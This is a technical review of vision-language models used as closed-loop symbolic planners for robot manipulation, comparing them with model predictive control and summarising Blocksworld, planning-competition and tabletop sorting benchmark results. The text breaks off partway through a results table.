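# Vision-language models as closed-loop symbolic planners for robots, and what control theory adds

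## Symbolic plans, feedback and predictive control

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Since 2022, robotics researchers have used first large language models, which handle only text, and then VLMs to plan a robot's actions. The VLM receives a picture of the scene and an instruction, such as "put the fruit on the plate and the rest in the basket". It produces a symbolic plan, a sequence of named actions such as pick(lemon) and place(lemon, plate). Lower-level software then turns each action into motion.

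Most factory robots need no such planner. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts robots on production lines, where engineers arrange the workspace to prevent surprises, with newer robots that face situations nobody could list in advance. A kitchen robot faces such situations constantly. A VLM is useful there because its training data already cover facts that an engineer would otherwise have to program, such as that a lemon is a fruit and a soup can is not.

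These models also have drawbacks, which *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) lists as slow inference, a weak connection between words and the physical scene, unforeseen failure modes and limited interpretability. A plan can make sense as text and still send the arm to the wrong place, and an engineer cannot inspect the model to predict when that will happen.

Engineers usually handle a component that makes errors by using feedback, which means measuring the result and correcting it. Control theory is the mathematics of feedback, and its strongest results prove that a system will stay within set limits. Whether any of these guarantees still hold with a VLM in the loop depends on how the loop works.

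### One instruction, from the image to the motors

*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tests several VLMs on the fruit-sorting task. A robot arm faces a table with a plate, a basket and some household objects. The prompt contains the goal, two images, the objects' coordinates and seven rules about order. For instance, the lemon must be on the plate before the tomato soup can goes into the basket, and the orange may not directly follow the lemon. The baseball must go into the basket right before or right after the tuna can, and the softball right after the baseball.

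Because the softball has to follow the baseball directly, the tuna can must come directly before the baseball, although no single rule requires this. Together, the rules also require the lemon to be first. One order that satisfies all seven rules is lemon, Rubik's cube, tomato soup can, tuna can, baseball, softball, Master Chef can, orange. Each of these eight objects needs one pick and one place, so the plan has sixteen actions.

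The planner may choose only two primitive actions, pick and place. In the real prompt, "place" takes a position (x, y) and a rotation angle instead of the word "plate", so the model must also decide where on the plate to put the lemon and leave room for the orange. Wang and colleagues supplied the object coordinates as text because the VLMs they tested could not estimate positions well enough from images alone. A script then extracts the actions from the model's reply, and a reply it cannot parse counts as a failure.

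Each action next goes to a motion planner, software that computes a path for the robot's joints. The planner checks the whole path for contact between the arm and every object, and rejects any path that would cause an unintended collision. Motor controllers then follow the accepted path.

The layers of such a system run at very different speeds. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that updates its map at about 2 Hz, plans its trajectory at about 10 Hz and runs its flight controller at about 200 Hz. A language model belongs in the slow layers, where the scene changes little before the model answers.

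Feedback can enter at each layer. The motor controllers continuously correct small position errors without changing the plan. The motion planner can report that it found no path to the chosen spot on the plate. A camera can show that the lemon rolled away after the gripper let go. Software or a person can also check the plan before anything moves.

### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

Wang and colleagues define an open-loop planner as one that writes a plan at the start and never revises it, and a closed-loop planner as one that writes at least one new plan during the task from updated information. The standard for closed-loop planning is undemanding, since a single revision is enough. The definitions cover only the planner, so a robot with an open-loop planner can still have motors that correct themselves hundreds of times a second.

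In closed-loop planning, the control horizon is the number of planned actions the robot executes before the planner plans again. Warm-starting means giving the planner its previous plan when it replans, possibly with a record of what succeeded and failed.

Wang and colleagues give three reasons to close the loop: the model's plan may be wrong, the robot may fail to execute a correct plan, and the surroundings may change. Replanning helps only if the new information reveals the fault. The next image will show a lemon on the floor, but it won't show that the robot broke an ordering rule by placing an orange straight after a lemon, because both fruits are on the plate as they should be. This may partly explain why replanning after failed actions helped the VLMs in Wang and colleagues' study place objects but did not clearly improve how well they followed the ordering rules.

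### How feedback reached the language model

Early language-model planners tended to propose steps that the robot could not carry out. A model that receives a request for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner in a kitchen that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in a system called SayCan by never letting the model write freely. SayCan has a fixed library of skills, each with a short description, and it scores every skill before each step:

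$$\text{score}(\text{skill}) = p(\text{description} \mid \text{instruction, steps so far}) \times p(\text{success} \mid \text{current state})$$

The language model supplies the first factor. The second comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to estimate from the camera image whether the skill would succeed. If no apple is in view, "pick up the apple" scores low even if the language model rates it highly. The robot executes the skill with the highest product, SayCan adds the skill's description to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until "done" scores highest.

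On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct and 74% of its executions successful. Without the estimate of whether each skill would succeed from the current state, only 67% of the plans were correct.

SayCan is closed-loop because its value functions respond to a new image before every step, and Wang and colleagues class it with the systems that replan after each action. The language model, which supplies the other half of the score, gets much less information. SayCan appends the chosen skill to the prompt even if the robot fails to carry it out, so if the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the necessary feedback may be missing when a skill fails.

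Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, filled that gap with text. After each skill, a success detector adds a line to the prompt stating whether the skill worked, and a second source lists the objects in view. The team ran 120 evaluations in a kitchen, and in some of them people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the instructions. Success feedback raised this to 48.7%, and success and object feedback together to 60.4%. The largest gain came on tasks that combined driving and grasping under disturbance, where SayCan completed none and the full version 75%. (SayCan's 30.8% is not comparable with its earlier 74%, because the tasks differed and the earlier test had no saboteurs.)

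In the kitchen, though, people provided the object lists instead of a vision system, so the 60.4% result relied on unusually accurate perception. A smaller tabletop experiment used automatic detection throughout. Over ten runs of each of two tasks, the success rate was 90% with both kinds of feedback and 20% for a version that observed the scene only once.

Huang and colleagues also recorded how the feedback loop fails. If the detector misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step. If it reports a false success, the plan moves on even though the step was not completed. Sometimes the planner ignored correct feedback and proposed actions on objects that were not there, so including feedback in the prompt does not ensure that the model's next answer reflects it.

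A year later, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, removed the translation into text. Their system, ViLa, passes the camera image directly to GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI. In each round, the model writes a plan for the whole remaining task, the robot executes only the first step, and the model receives a new image and the list of executed steps.

The team compared this with an open-loop version on four tasks that call for a change of course, with ten variations of each:

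| Task | What makes feedback necessary | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | Random noise in the arm's position controller | 20% | 90% |
| Pack chip bags | An experimenter takes packed bags out again | 0% | 100% |
| Find a stapler | It may be in either of two drawers or a cabinet | 30% | 90% |
| Hand over a cola | The robot must wait until a person takes the can | 20% | 80% |

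The gap is large partly because Hu and colleagues chose tasks in which a plan made in advance can succeed only by luck. The stapler could be in any of three places, so a blind guess would be right a third of the time, which is about how often the open-loop version succeeded. The experiment shows that a VLM can use new images to recover, but not how much replanning helps when nobody interferes.

### Model predictive control

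ViLa plans the whole task, executes one step and plans again. Model predictive control (MPC), an older method from control engineering, works in a similar way. It solves for a sequence of future actions, executes the first few, measures the result and solves again. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) describes the simplest common form.

The state $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the system, such as positions and velocities, and the input $u$ is the command. A linear model predicts the next state from the current one: $x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k$, with known matrices $A$ and $B$. If the aim is to bring the state to zero, the controller solves the following problem at every time step $k$:

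$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \left( x_i^\top Q\, x_i + u_i^\top R\, u_i \right) + x_N^\top Q_f\, x_N$$

subject to

$$x_0 = \text{the measured state}, \qquad x_{i+1} = A x_i + B u_i, \qquad x_i \in \mathcal{X}, \quad u_i \in \mathcal{U}, \qquad x_N \in \mathcal{X}_f .$$

Here $x_i$ is the predicted state $i$ steps from now, and $N$ is the prediction horizon, the number of steps the controller looks ahead. The controller minimises the cost, whose first term penalises distance from the target and whose second penalises large commands. The engineer sets the balance between them through the matrices $Q$ and $R$. The last term penalises any distance remaining at the end of the horizon. The dynamics and constraints appear below the cost. The dynamics relate each predicted state to the previous one. The set $\mathcal{X}$ contains the permitted states, $\mathcal{U}$ contains the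 permitted commands, and the prediction must end in the terminal set $\mathcal{X}_f$.

The controller then runs a loop:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Solve the problem above for the best sequence of $N$ inputs.
3. Apply the first input and discard the others.
4. Return to the first step with a new measurement.

Suppose a gripper is 3 cm from its target and can move at most 1 cm per step. Its controller plans three steps ahead, and each plan must end on the target. The only solution is three full moves, of which the controller makes the first before planning again. If the gripper slips and 2.3 cm remain instead of 2, the controller plans from 2.3 cm. But if someone knocks the arm back to 3.5 cm, no three moves can reach the target, and the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. Control engineers try to rule out such failures by proving recursive feasibility, which means that if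 a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at every later planning step.

### The same loop with a prompted model

Wang and colleagues describe planning with a VLM in these terms. Their closed-loop prompt even names MPC and explains the procedure to the model. The parts correspond as follows:

| In MPC | In the fruit-sorting task |
|---|---|
| Measured state | New images and object coordinates |
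| Cost | The instruction: fruit on the plate, the rest in the basket |
| Dynamics | Whatever the VLM's training has captured about how objects behave |
| Constraints | The ordering rules, and unstated needs such as not blocking a later placement |
| Prediction horizon | The whole remaining task, since the model writes a complete plan every time |
| Inputs applied before solving again | The control horizon |
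| Previous solution as a starting point | Warm-starting |

The comparison is useful for designing experiments because it identifies quantities that an engineer can vary, such as the control horizon, which most earlier work had fixed without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues use it this way and prove no theorem from it.

The comparison with model predictive control (MPC) soon breaks down mathematically, starting with the cost function. An MPC solver assigns a cost to each candidate plan and searches for the plan with the lowest cost. A VLM instead generates its answer one fragment of text at a time. Wang and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls random variation, to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next fragment. The resulting text may still describe a bad plan, and there is no way to obtain the plan's cost from it or check how far the plan is from the best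 one.

The dynamics are also hard to examine in a VLM. An engineer can compare $A$ and $B$ with measurements from the robot and bound the error. Whatever a VLM has learned about rolling lemons is spread over billions of parameters, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. Wang and colleagues saw little effect of wording in their initial experiments but did not test it systematically.

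Constraints matter most for safety. An MPC solver that works correctly either returns a sequence that satisfies the constraints in its model of the system or reports that it found none. A constraint in a VLM prompt is only input text, so the output may violate it. The fruit-sorting prompt, for example, limits x to values between −0.5 and 0.5, but its own sample answer puts an apple at x = 0.51. A solver with that limit would exclude the value, whereas a VLM can copy it into a plan without any sign that the plan breaks a rule.

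The theorems of MPC depend on these missing parts. Fink's proof of recursive feasibility assumes that the next state equals the predicted one and that the system can always remain inside the terminal set. His proof of stability shows that the optimal cost never rises from one step to the next, but a planner without a cost has no such value to track. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) proves both properties without a terminal set, but only for states inside certified regions.

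No other general theory currently fills this gap. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that combines the two fields and describes it as fragmented, with no unified framework. Guarantees for a robot with a VLM planner therefore have to come from components around the model.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

Feedback is supposed to make a VLM planner more predictable, and that word covers three properties which call for different evidence.

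Output is repeatable if the same prompt and image always produce the same plan. Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing repeatability by sending an identical query twice. Repeatability helps engineers reproduce an error and trace its cause. It doesn't make the plan correct, since a planner can make the same mistake every time, such as putting the orange straight after the lemon.

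Another is a known failure rate, where individual plans may vary but the operator knows how often the robot fails over many tasks. Estimating this rate takes many trials. On each of two of its four tasks, ViLa succeeded in nine out of ten trials, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to above 99% at the 95% confidence level. The rate also depends on the test conditions. When Ahn and colleagues moved SayCan from a mock kitchen to a real one, with the same 101 instructions, successful executions fell from 74% to 60%, while the share of correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%.

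The strictest property is confinement to a safe set, which means that the robot never leaves a defined range of states, whatever text the model produces. Establishing this requires a component outside the model that blocks or alters unsafe actions, such as a safety filter on the motor commands, and a proof under stated assumptions about the robot and its sensors. Successful trials cannot establish it, however many there are. The motion planner in the fruit-sorting task provides a limited guarantee of this kind. If the object positions it receives are correct, it rejects any path that would cause an unintended collision, whether the plan is good or bad. It does not check the order of the fruit, so it will carry out a plan that breaks all seven rules if the plan causes no such collision.

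## Planning without feedback: language models on classical planning problems

When a robot with a VLM planner fails, it is often unclear whether the model wrote a bad plan, misread the image, or wrote a good plan that the gripper failed to carry out. Classical planning problems rule out the last two causes because the model receives a complete written description of the starting situation, the permitted actions and the goal, and every action has exactly its stated effect. The model writes one plan, and software can check whether it works.

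### A Blocksworld problem and its validator

The best-known of these problems is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, one block at a time. Researchers usually write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which lists the preconditions and effects of every action. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, give a small example. The red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. Four actions are enough:

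| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is on orange with nothing on top, and the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow, and orange is clear |
| Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table, and the hand is empty |
| Pick up orange | Orange is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
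| Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange, and red is clear | Orange is on red, and the hand is empty |

VAL, the standard plan validator, works through a plan in the same way. It stores the current state as a list of facts and checks that each action's preconditions are in the list. If one is missing, it rejects the plan. Otherwise, it updates the list with the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the facts satisfy the goal. If a plan left out the second step above, VAL would reject it at "pick up orange" because the hand would still be holding the yellow block.

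GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, took six actions to solve this example because it unnecessarily moved the red block to the table. The plan still passes because most of these tests accept any valid plan, however long.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

PlanBench contains 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each. GPT-4 solved 206 of them, or 34%. PlanBench also tests skills that a closed-loop planner needs. GPT-4 correctly predicted the state after a given sequence of actions 32% of the time. In a replanning test, the software ran part of a correct plan, moved the held block onto another clear block and accurately reported the change to the model. GPT-4 then wrote a valid new plan in 48% of cases.

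The PlanBench team replaced the names to test whether the model was using the stated rules or its familiarity with blocks. In the renamed version that *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) uses, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and a starting state may specify that object a craves object b. The rules are the same, and a classical planner is unaffected because it uses names only to tell things apart. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues found that GPT-4's score fell from 34% to 4% with misleading words and to 2% with random strings. They concluded that the models mostly matched patterns. Training GPT-3, an older model, on 1,000 further problems with solutions raised its score only to about 20%.

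The first large improvement came with reasoning models, which generate long hidden reasoning before they answer. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the 600 problems in their ordinary form, 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when the names were random strings. It solved only 23.6% of 110 longer problems, which needed at least 20 actions. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

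The same team gave o1-preview 100 problems with goals that no plan could reach. It called 27% of them unsolvable but wrote a full plan for 54%. An MPC solver would have reported such a problem as infeasible.

### Frontier models against classical planners

PlanBench's problems are too small to separate current models. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. (The paper was first titled *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, and the revised version adds newer models.) Each language model had one attempt per task, without tools, and VAL checked the result. Three classical planners, Scorpion Maidu, DecStar and LAMA, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion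 Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA is a common older baseline.

| Planner | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
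| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small enough to treat as a tie. When random names replaced the meaningful ones, Gemini's score in Transport, a delivery domain, rose from 30 to 34 of 45 tasks. Removing information should not help, and each task was attempted only once, so differences of a few tasks are probably chance. The effect of random names is clearer in the weaker models. GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks with them, and DeepSeek-R1 solved two fifths fewer.

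Familiarity could still explain part of the result. Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total when the names changed.

Results also varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools and tightens nuts, and 44 in Childsnack, where it makes and serves sandwiches. In Rovers, where several vehicles must divide up a survey, it solved 16, compared with LAMA's 34. It also solved fewer tasks than any of the three classical planners in Sokoban, where an agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the goal unreachable.

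On very large but regular problems, language models can be well ahead. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to overload classical planners, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, built Blocksworld problems for which a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

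$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{T}} 2 \cdot \text{depth}(b) + 2\,(|\mathcal{T}| - 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of blocks that belong in the goal tower, and depth is the number of blocks on top of each one. In the example above, orange has one block on it and red has none, which gives 2 + 2 = 4 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA failed or produced longer plans than necessary from about 25 goal blocks, and A*, a search method that guarantees the shortest plan, solved no problems within 60 seconds.

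The formula also shows why these problems suit a language model. Each goal block can be uncovered separately and the tower then built from the bottom, so a short special-purpose program could solve them all. General planners search without using this shortcut. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each starting tower, so that the shortcut no longer applied, the model solved about as many problems as before (58%), but the share with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Those figures also fit poorly with their claim that the model follows the optimal length with near-perfect precision.

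### Whether language models can plan

This evidence can be read as showing that language models do not plan reliably by themselves. Valmeekam and colleagues held that view in 2024 even after o1's high score, because no particular plan was guaranteed to be correct and performance fell on longer problems. *Search, Fail, Recover* (July 2026) still repeats the claim that standard models fail on Blocksworld beyond a few blocks, citing work from 2023 and 2024. The claim still has support for models without extended reasoning, since GPT-4.1 solved only 20 of the 360 competition tasks.

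Corrêa and colleagues think the progress from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro comes close to establishing that language models can plan. The claim that they cannot plan no longer holds for the strongest reasoning models on standard domains, and newer models have appeared since these tests.

The two sides measure different things, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Corrêa and colleagues count solved tasks, while the sceptics ask whether a user can trust the next plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 tasks unsolved, and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu left 126. When Scorpion Maidu fails, it runs out of time or memory and returns nothing. A language model may instead return an invalid plan that is formatted like a valid one and just as fluent, and this experiment relied on VAL to tell them apart. A robot can wait or call for help when it has no plan, but it will start to carry out an invalid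 one.

Both sides also give similar engineering advice. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) treats o1 as a much better but still fallible source of plans for an external checker to verify, and Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining language models with the guarantees of classical planners.

### Why one plan is hard to predict

An average score is a poor guide to how a model will do with a particular prompt, partly because wording affects the results. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems when the prompt described them in English and 75 when it gave them in PDDL, each time with one worked example. Adding a worked example can also lower the score. In Valmeekam and colleagues' later comparison, it reduced the score of Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B from 62.6% to 47.3%.

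Recent models still depend heavily on the prompt. Li and Kingsford (2026), in *Means-Ends Analysis Helps LLMs Plan in Continuous-State Domains*, asked models to mix liquids by pouring measured amounts between vessels. Pouring a volume $v$ from vessel $i$ into vessel $j$ changes the concentration of each ingredient in $j$ to

$$c_j' = \frac{\text{vol}_j\, c_j + v\, c_i}{\text{vol}_j + v}.$$

The model must calculate $v$ because it has no list of possible volumes to choose from. In the harder problems, liquids can reach the target only through an intermediate vessel, and the model must also work out the mixture in that vessel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 33% of these harder problems with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, and 87% with a prompt that made it break the goal into smaller goals and write down the full state after every pour. Li and Kingsford switched off the models' built-in reasoning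 mode to isolate the effect of the prompt, so the gap may be smaller in normal use.

The same prompt can produce different plans each time it is run. Li and Kingsford ran every problem three times. With the ordinary prompt, Claude solved an average of 33% of the harder problems per run, but it solved 64% of them at least once. These percentages imply that Claude solved at least 25 of the 53 harder problems in one run and failed to solve them in another. Deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words may account for much of this variation.

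Setting the temperature to zero removes that randomness, and Valmeekam and colleagues described their models in 2023 as deterministic for this reason. A hosted model's output can still vary, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can therefore change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds up a huge number of such values to score each possible next fragment of text. The server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip does the additions. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. Usually this has no effect, but if two fragments are almost tied, their ranking can flip. The model might then output "baseball" where it had earlier output "tuna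 can", and the rest of the text would build on that change.

Engineers can avoid this by running a model on their own hardware with software that fixes the order of the additions. Users of commercial models often lack that option, and some cannot choose the temperature either. Corrêa and colleagues had to run GPT-5 at a temperature of 1.0, the only value allowed.

A VLM can also start from the wrong facts. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, describes how an error in reading the image may stay hidden until the robot touches something several steps later. If the model mistakes the tomato soup can for the tuna can, its plan may be logical but wrong for the objects actually on the table. A validator that got its facts from the same misread image would also accept the plan.

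A plan can also contain impossible numbers, such as the out-of-range coordinate in the fruit-sorting prompt. In the liquid-mixing tests, one failed plan included pouring from a vessel that an earlier step had emptied.

### How errors add up over fourteen actions

Suppose a robot has to move seven objects, with one pick and one place for each. If every action succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing all $n$ actions is $p^n$. For 14 actions:

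$$0.95^{14} \approx 0.49, \qquad 0.99^{14} \approx 0.87 .$$

An action that works 19 times out of 20 therefore gives a task that fails slightly more often than it succeeds. Feedback improves the figure without making the actions themselves any better. If the robot notices and repairs a share $r$ of its failures, the chance of completing the task becomes

$$\left[\,1-(1-p)(1-r)\,\right]^n .$$

With $p = 0.95$ and half of the failures repaired, this is $0.975^{14}$, or about 70%. Repairing four out of five failures would bring it to 87%, the same as raising every action's reliability to 99%. The formula assumes that a repair always works and damages nothing.

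Its other assumption, that each action has the same independent chance of failure, does not hold for written plans. The o1-preview results allow a rough check. The short problems needed at least 2 actions each, so a 97.8% success rate implies a per-action rate of at least 98.9% if the rate is constant. That would give a success rate of at least 64% on problems of up to 40 actions, and o1-preview scored 23.6% on problems of 20 to 40. Errors per action evidently became more common as the problems grew. (The longer problems also had more blocks, so length may not be the only cause.)

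Newer models also depart from the formula in the opposite direction. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps in the competition tasks. At a constant 99% success rate per step, a plan that long would succeed about three times in a hundred million. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 units of reasoning text per step of the optimal plan on problems it solved, while its failures clustered at the longest reasoning texts. As problems grew, it went from solving them to failing intermittently, and then to failing on most of them. This looks more like a procedure that either works for the whole problem or breaks down than like a separate risk of error at every step.

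Physical actions may follow the formula more closely when they fail for unrelated reasons, such as a slippery can followed by a badly lit one. But a camera that is a centimetre out of alignment will spoil many grasps in the same session, and retrying with the same camera won't help. An earlier action can also cause a later failure, as when a lemon left in the middle of the plate makes the orange's placement fail six actions later. The 49%, 87% and 70% therefore illustrate how quickly small error rates accumulate, but a real robot's success rate has to be measured in trials of the whole task.

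### From written problems to a robot

A high score on these tests shows that a model can put actions in a workable order when it is given the objects, rules and goal in exact form. In a kitchen, the planner must get the objects from a picture and the goal from a sentence, and nobody has written down every precondition.

The test problems are also deterministic. If the preconditions for "pick up orange" are met, the hand always ends up holding the orange block, whereas a real gripper can miss. SayCan's robot often failed to carry out plans that people had judged correct. Better planning can't prevent such failures from ruining a task unless the planner also learns that something went wrong.

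Even a correct and complete plan may be unsafe to execute. Kim and colleagues point out that a robot can finish its task while taking hidden risks, such as pressing too hard on an object. VAL checks only the facts in its list, which does not include force in Blocksworld.

Planning time also matters on a robot, though it is harmless on a benchmark. GPT-5.2 took about 102 seconds on average for the large problems in *SafeGen-LLM*. At that speed, a robot that stopped to replan after every second action of a 14-action task would need seven plans and spend about 12 minutes waiting for them. A table with eight objects is much easier than those problems and should take less time, but each extra round of planning still delays the robot, and the scene can change while the model is planning.

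## Open-loop and closed-loop planning compared on a tabletop robot

A Blocksworld test ends when the model has written its plan. Wang and colleagues kept much of its simplicity, with two permitted actions, exact object positions and written rules, but they had a simulated robot arm carry out the plan and report failures. They first ask whether replanning helps when nothing in the scene moves by itself. ViLa's trials did not answer this because their tasks were designed to require feedback.

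In these trials, objects stay where they are until the robot moves them, and no new objects appear. The team excluded moving scenes because they favour a planner that observes the scene often, regardless of how well it reasons. In a static scene, any benefit from replanning must come mainly from correcting the model's own mistakes.

Wang, Karnik and colleagues first published *Using Vision Language Models as Closed-Loop Symbolic Planners for Robotic Applications* in November 2025 with the subtitle "A Control-Theoretic Perspective". The revised version has the subtitle "A Brief Overview and Benchmarks". The public record still listed only the first version in February 2026, so the new subtitle is more recent. The revision keeps the comparison with model predictive control but describes its approach as empirical and practical, and its abstract no longer calls the findings "broadly applicable".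 The evidence in both versions consists of success rates from trials.

### Four sorting tasks

In the simplest environment, CUBE-EASY, the robot packs coloured boxes into a basket. The prompt lists six rules, including "The grey box must be placed right before or after the brown box" and "The black box and cyan box cannot be placed consecutively". The rules name seven boxes, which makes 14 actions. Of the 5,040 possible packing orders, only 16 satisfy all six rules. For example, the cyan box must come first because the rules, individually or in combination, require every other box to follow it.

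YCB-EASY replaces the boxes with household objects from a standard robotics set. Its rules are the same as those of CUBE-EASY except for the object names. For example, the lemon replaces the cyan box and the tuna can replaces the brown box. The two tasks therefore pose the same ordering problem, much like Blocksworld and its renamed version, but the objects' different shapes change the problem of fitting everything into the basket.

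YCB-MEDIUM, the fruit-sorting task, adds a second destination (the plate) and an eighth object (the softball), which must go in right after the baseball. If "right after" means with nothing in between, 8 of the 40,320 possible orders remain.

The task in YCB-HARD is to make a fruit salad, and the rules no longer name every object they apply to. The prompt states that the user dislikes sour fruit, that unused ingredients must go into the basket before the salad is made, and that the lemon must not go in first. The model has to work out that the lemon is sour, that it therefore belongs in the basket, and that another unused item must go in before it. The prompt also gives two conflicting ranges for the workspace coordinates, −0.5 to 0.5 and −1 to 1.

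In all four environments, the model receives two images and the objects' positions as text, and it chooses the coordinates for every "place" action. The motion planner rejects paths that would cause an unintended collision, so badly chosen coordinates make the action fail.

### How the comparison worked

The team tested three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-17B. They ran each model from 50 random starting conditions in each environment. Each pairing of a model and an environment is a scenario, for 12 in total.

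The closed-loop planner starts from the same plan as the open-loop planner, so a luckier first plan can't explain any difference between them. Its control horizon is the length of the whole task, so in effect it replans only when an action fails. The prompt for the new plan contains new images and positions, the previous plan, and the status of each of its actions. The model must consider why the action failed, then write a complete sequence of actions from the current state to the end of the task.

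The team capped the number of model queries per trial at $2k$ divided by the control horizon, where $k$ is the fewest actions that complete the task. With a horizon of $k$, the cap is two, so the closed-loop planner in this comparison had very little opportunity for trial and error.

To decide whether a difference between the planners was more than chance, the team used a two-proportion z-test:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p\,(1-p)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1} + \dfrac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

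Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of trials, and $p$ is the success rate of both groups combined. If the planners were equally good, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and the team treated a difference as significant when $z$ fell outside that range. The trial counts exclude trials in which the motion planner malfunctioned, so they are sometimes below 50.

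### Three scores for one trial

The study scores placement and ordering separately as well as together:

- The Goal Achieved Rate is the share of trials in which the robot puts every object where it belongs, in any order.
- The Task Completion Rate is the share in which it puts every object where it belongs and also obeys all the ordering rules.
- The Correct Final Logical Plan Rate is the share in which the planner's final plan obeys all the ordering rules, whether or not the objects reach their places.

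Suppose that in YCB-MEDIUM the model plans to put the orange on the plate right after the lemon, and to place the softball at a spot in the basket already occupied by the tuna can. The motion planner finds no permissible path for the softball. With the open-loop planner, the softball never reaches the basket, and the trial fails on all three measures.

With the closed-loop planner, the model receives a report that placing the softball failed and chooses a free spot, so all eight objects end up where they belong. The trial now counts towards the Goal Achieved Rate. It still fails on task completion and on the logical plan, because the orange followed the lemon. A plan with the correct order but one impossible coordinate would pass only on the logical plan.

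### Results

Replanning after failures raised the Goal Achieved Rate in all 12 scenarios, by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Seven of the increases, marked with an asterisk in the table, were significant. Each cell gives the open-loop rate and then the closed-loop rate, in per cent.

| Environment | Model | Goal achieved | Task completed | Final plan in correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
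| CUBE-EASY | GPT-4.1-mini | 62.0 → 72.0 | 52.0 → 62.0 | 84 → 84 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 16.0 → 38.0* | 14.0 → 34.0 | 88 → 90 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 85.7 → 95.9 | 71.4 → 79.6 | 84 → 84 |
| YCB-EASY | GPT-4.1-mini | 40.0 → 64.6* | 40.0 → 64.6 | 100 → 100 |
| | Gemini-2.5-flash | 58.0 → 76.0 | 54.0 → 72.0 | 96 → 96 |
| | Llama-4-Maverick | 12.0 → 20.0 | 10.0 → 18.0 | 84 → 84 |
| YCB-MEDIUM | GPT-4.1-mini | 68.8 → 95.6* | 8.3 → 8.9 | 10 → 10 |
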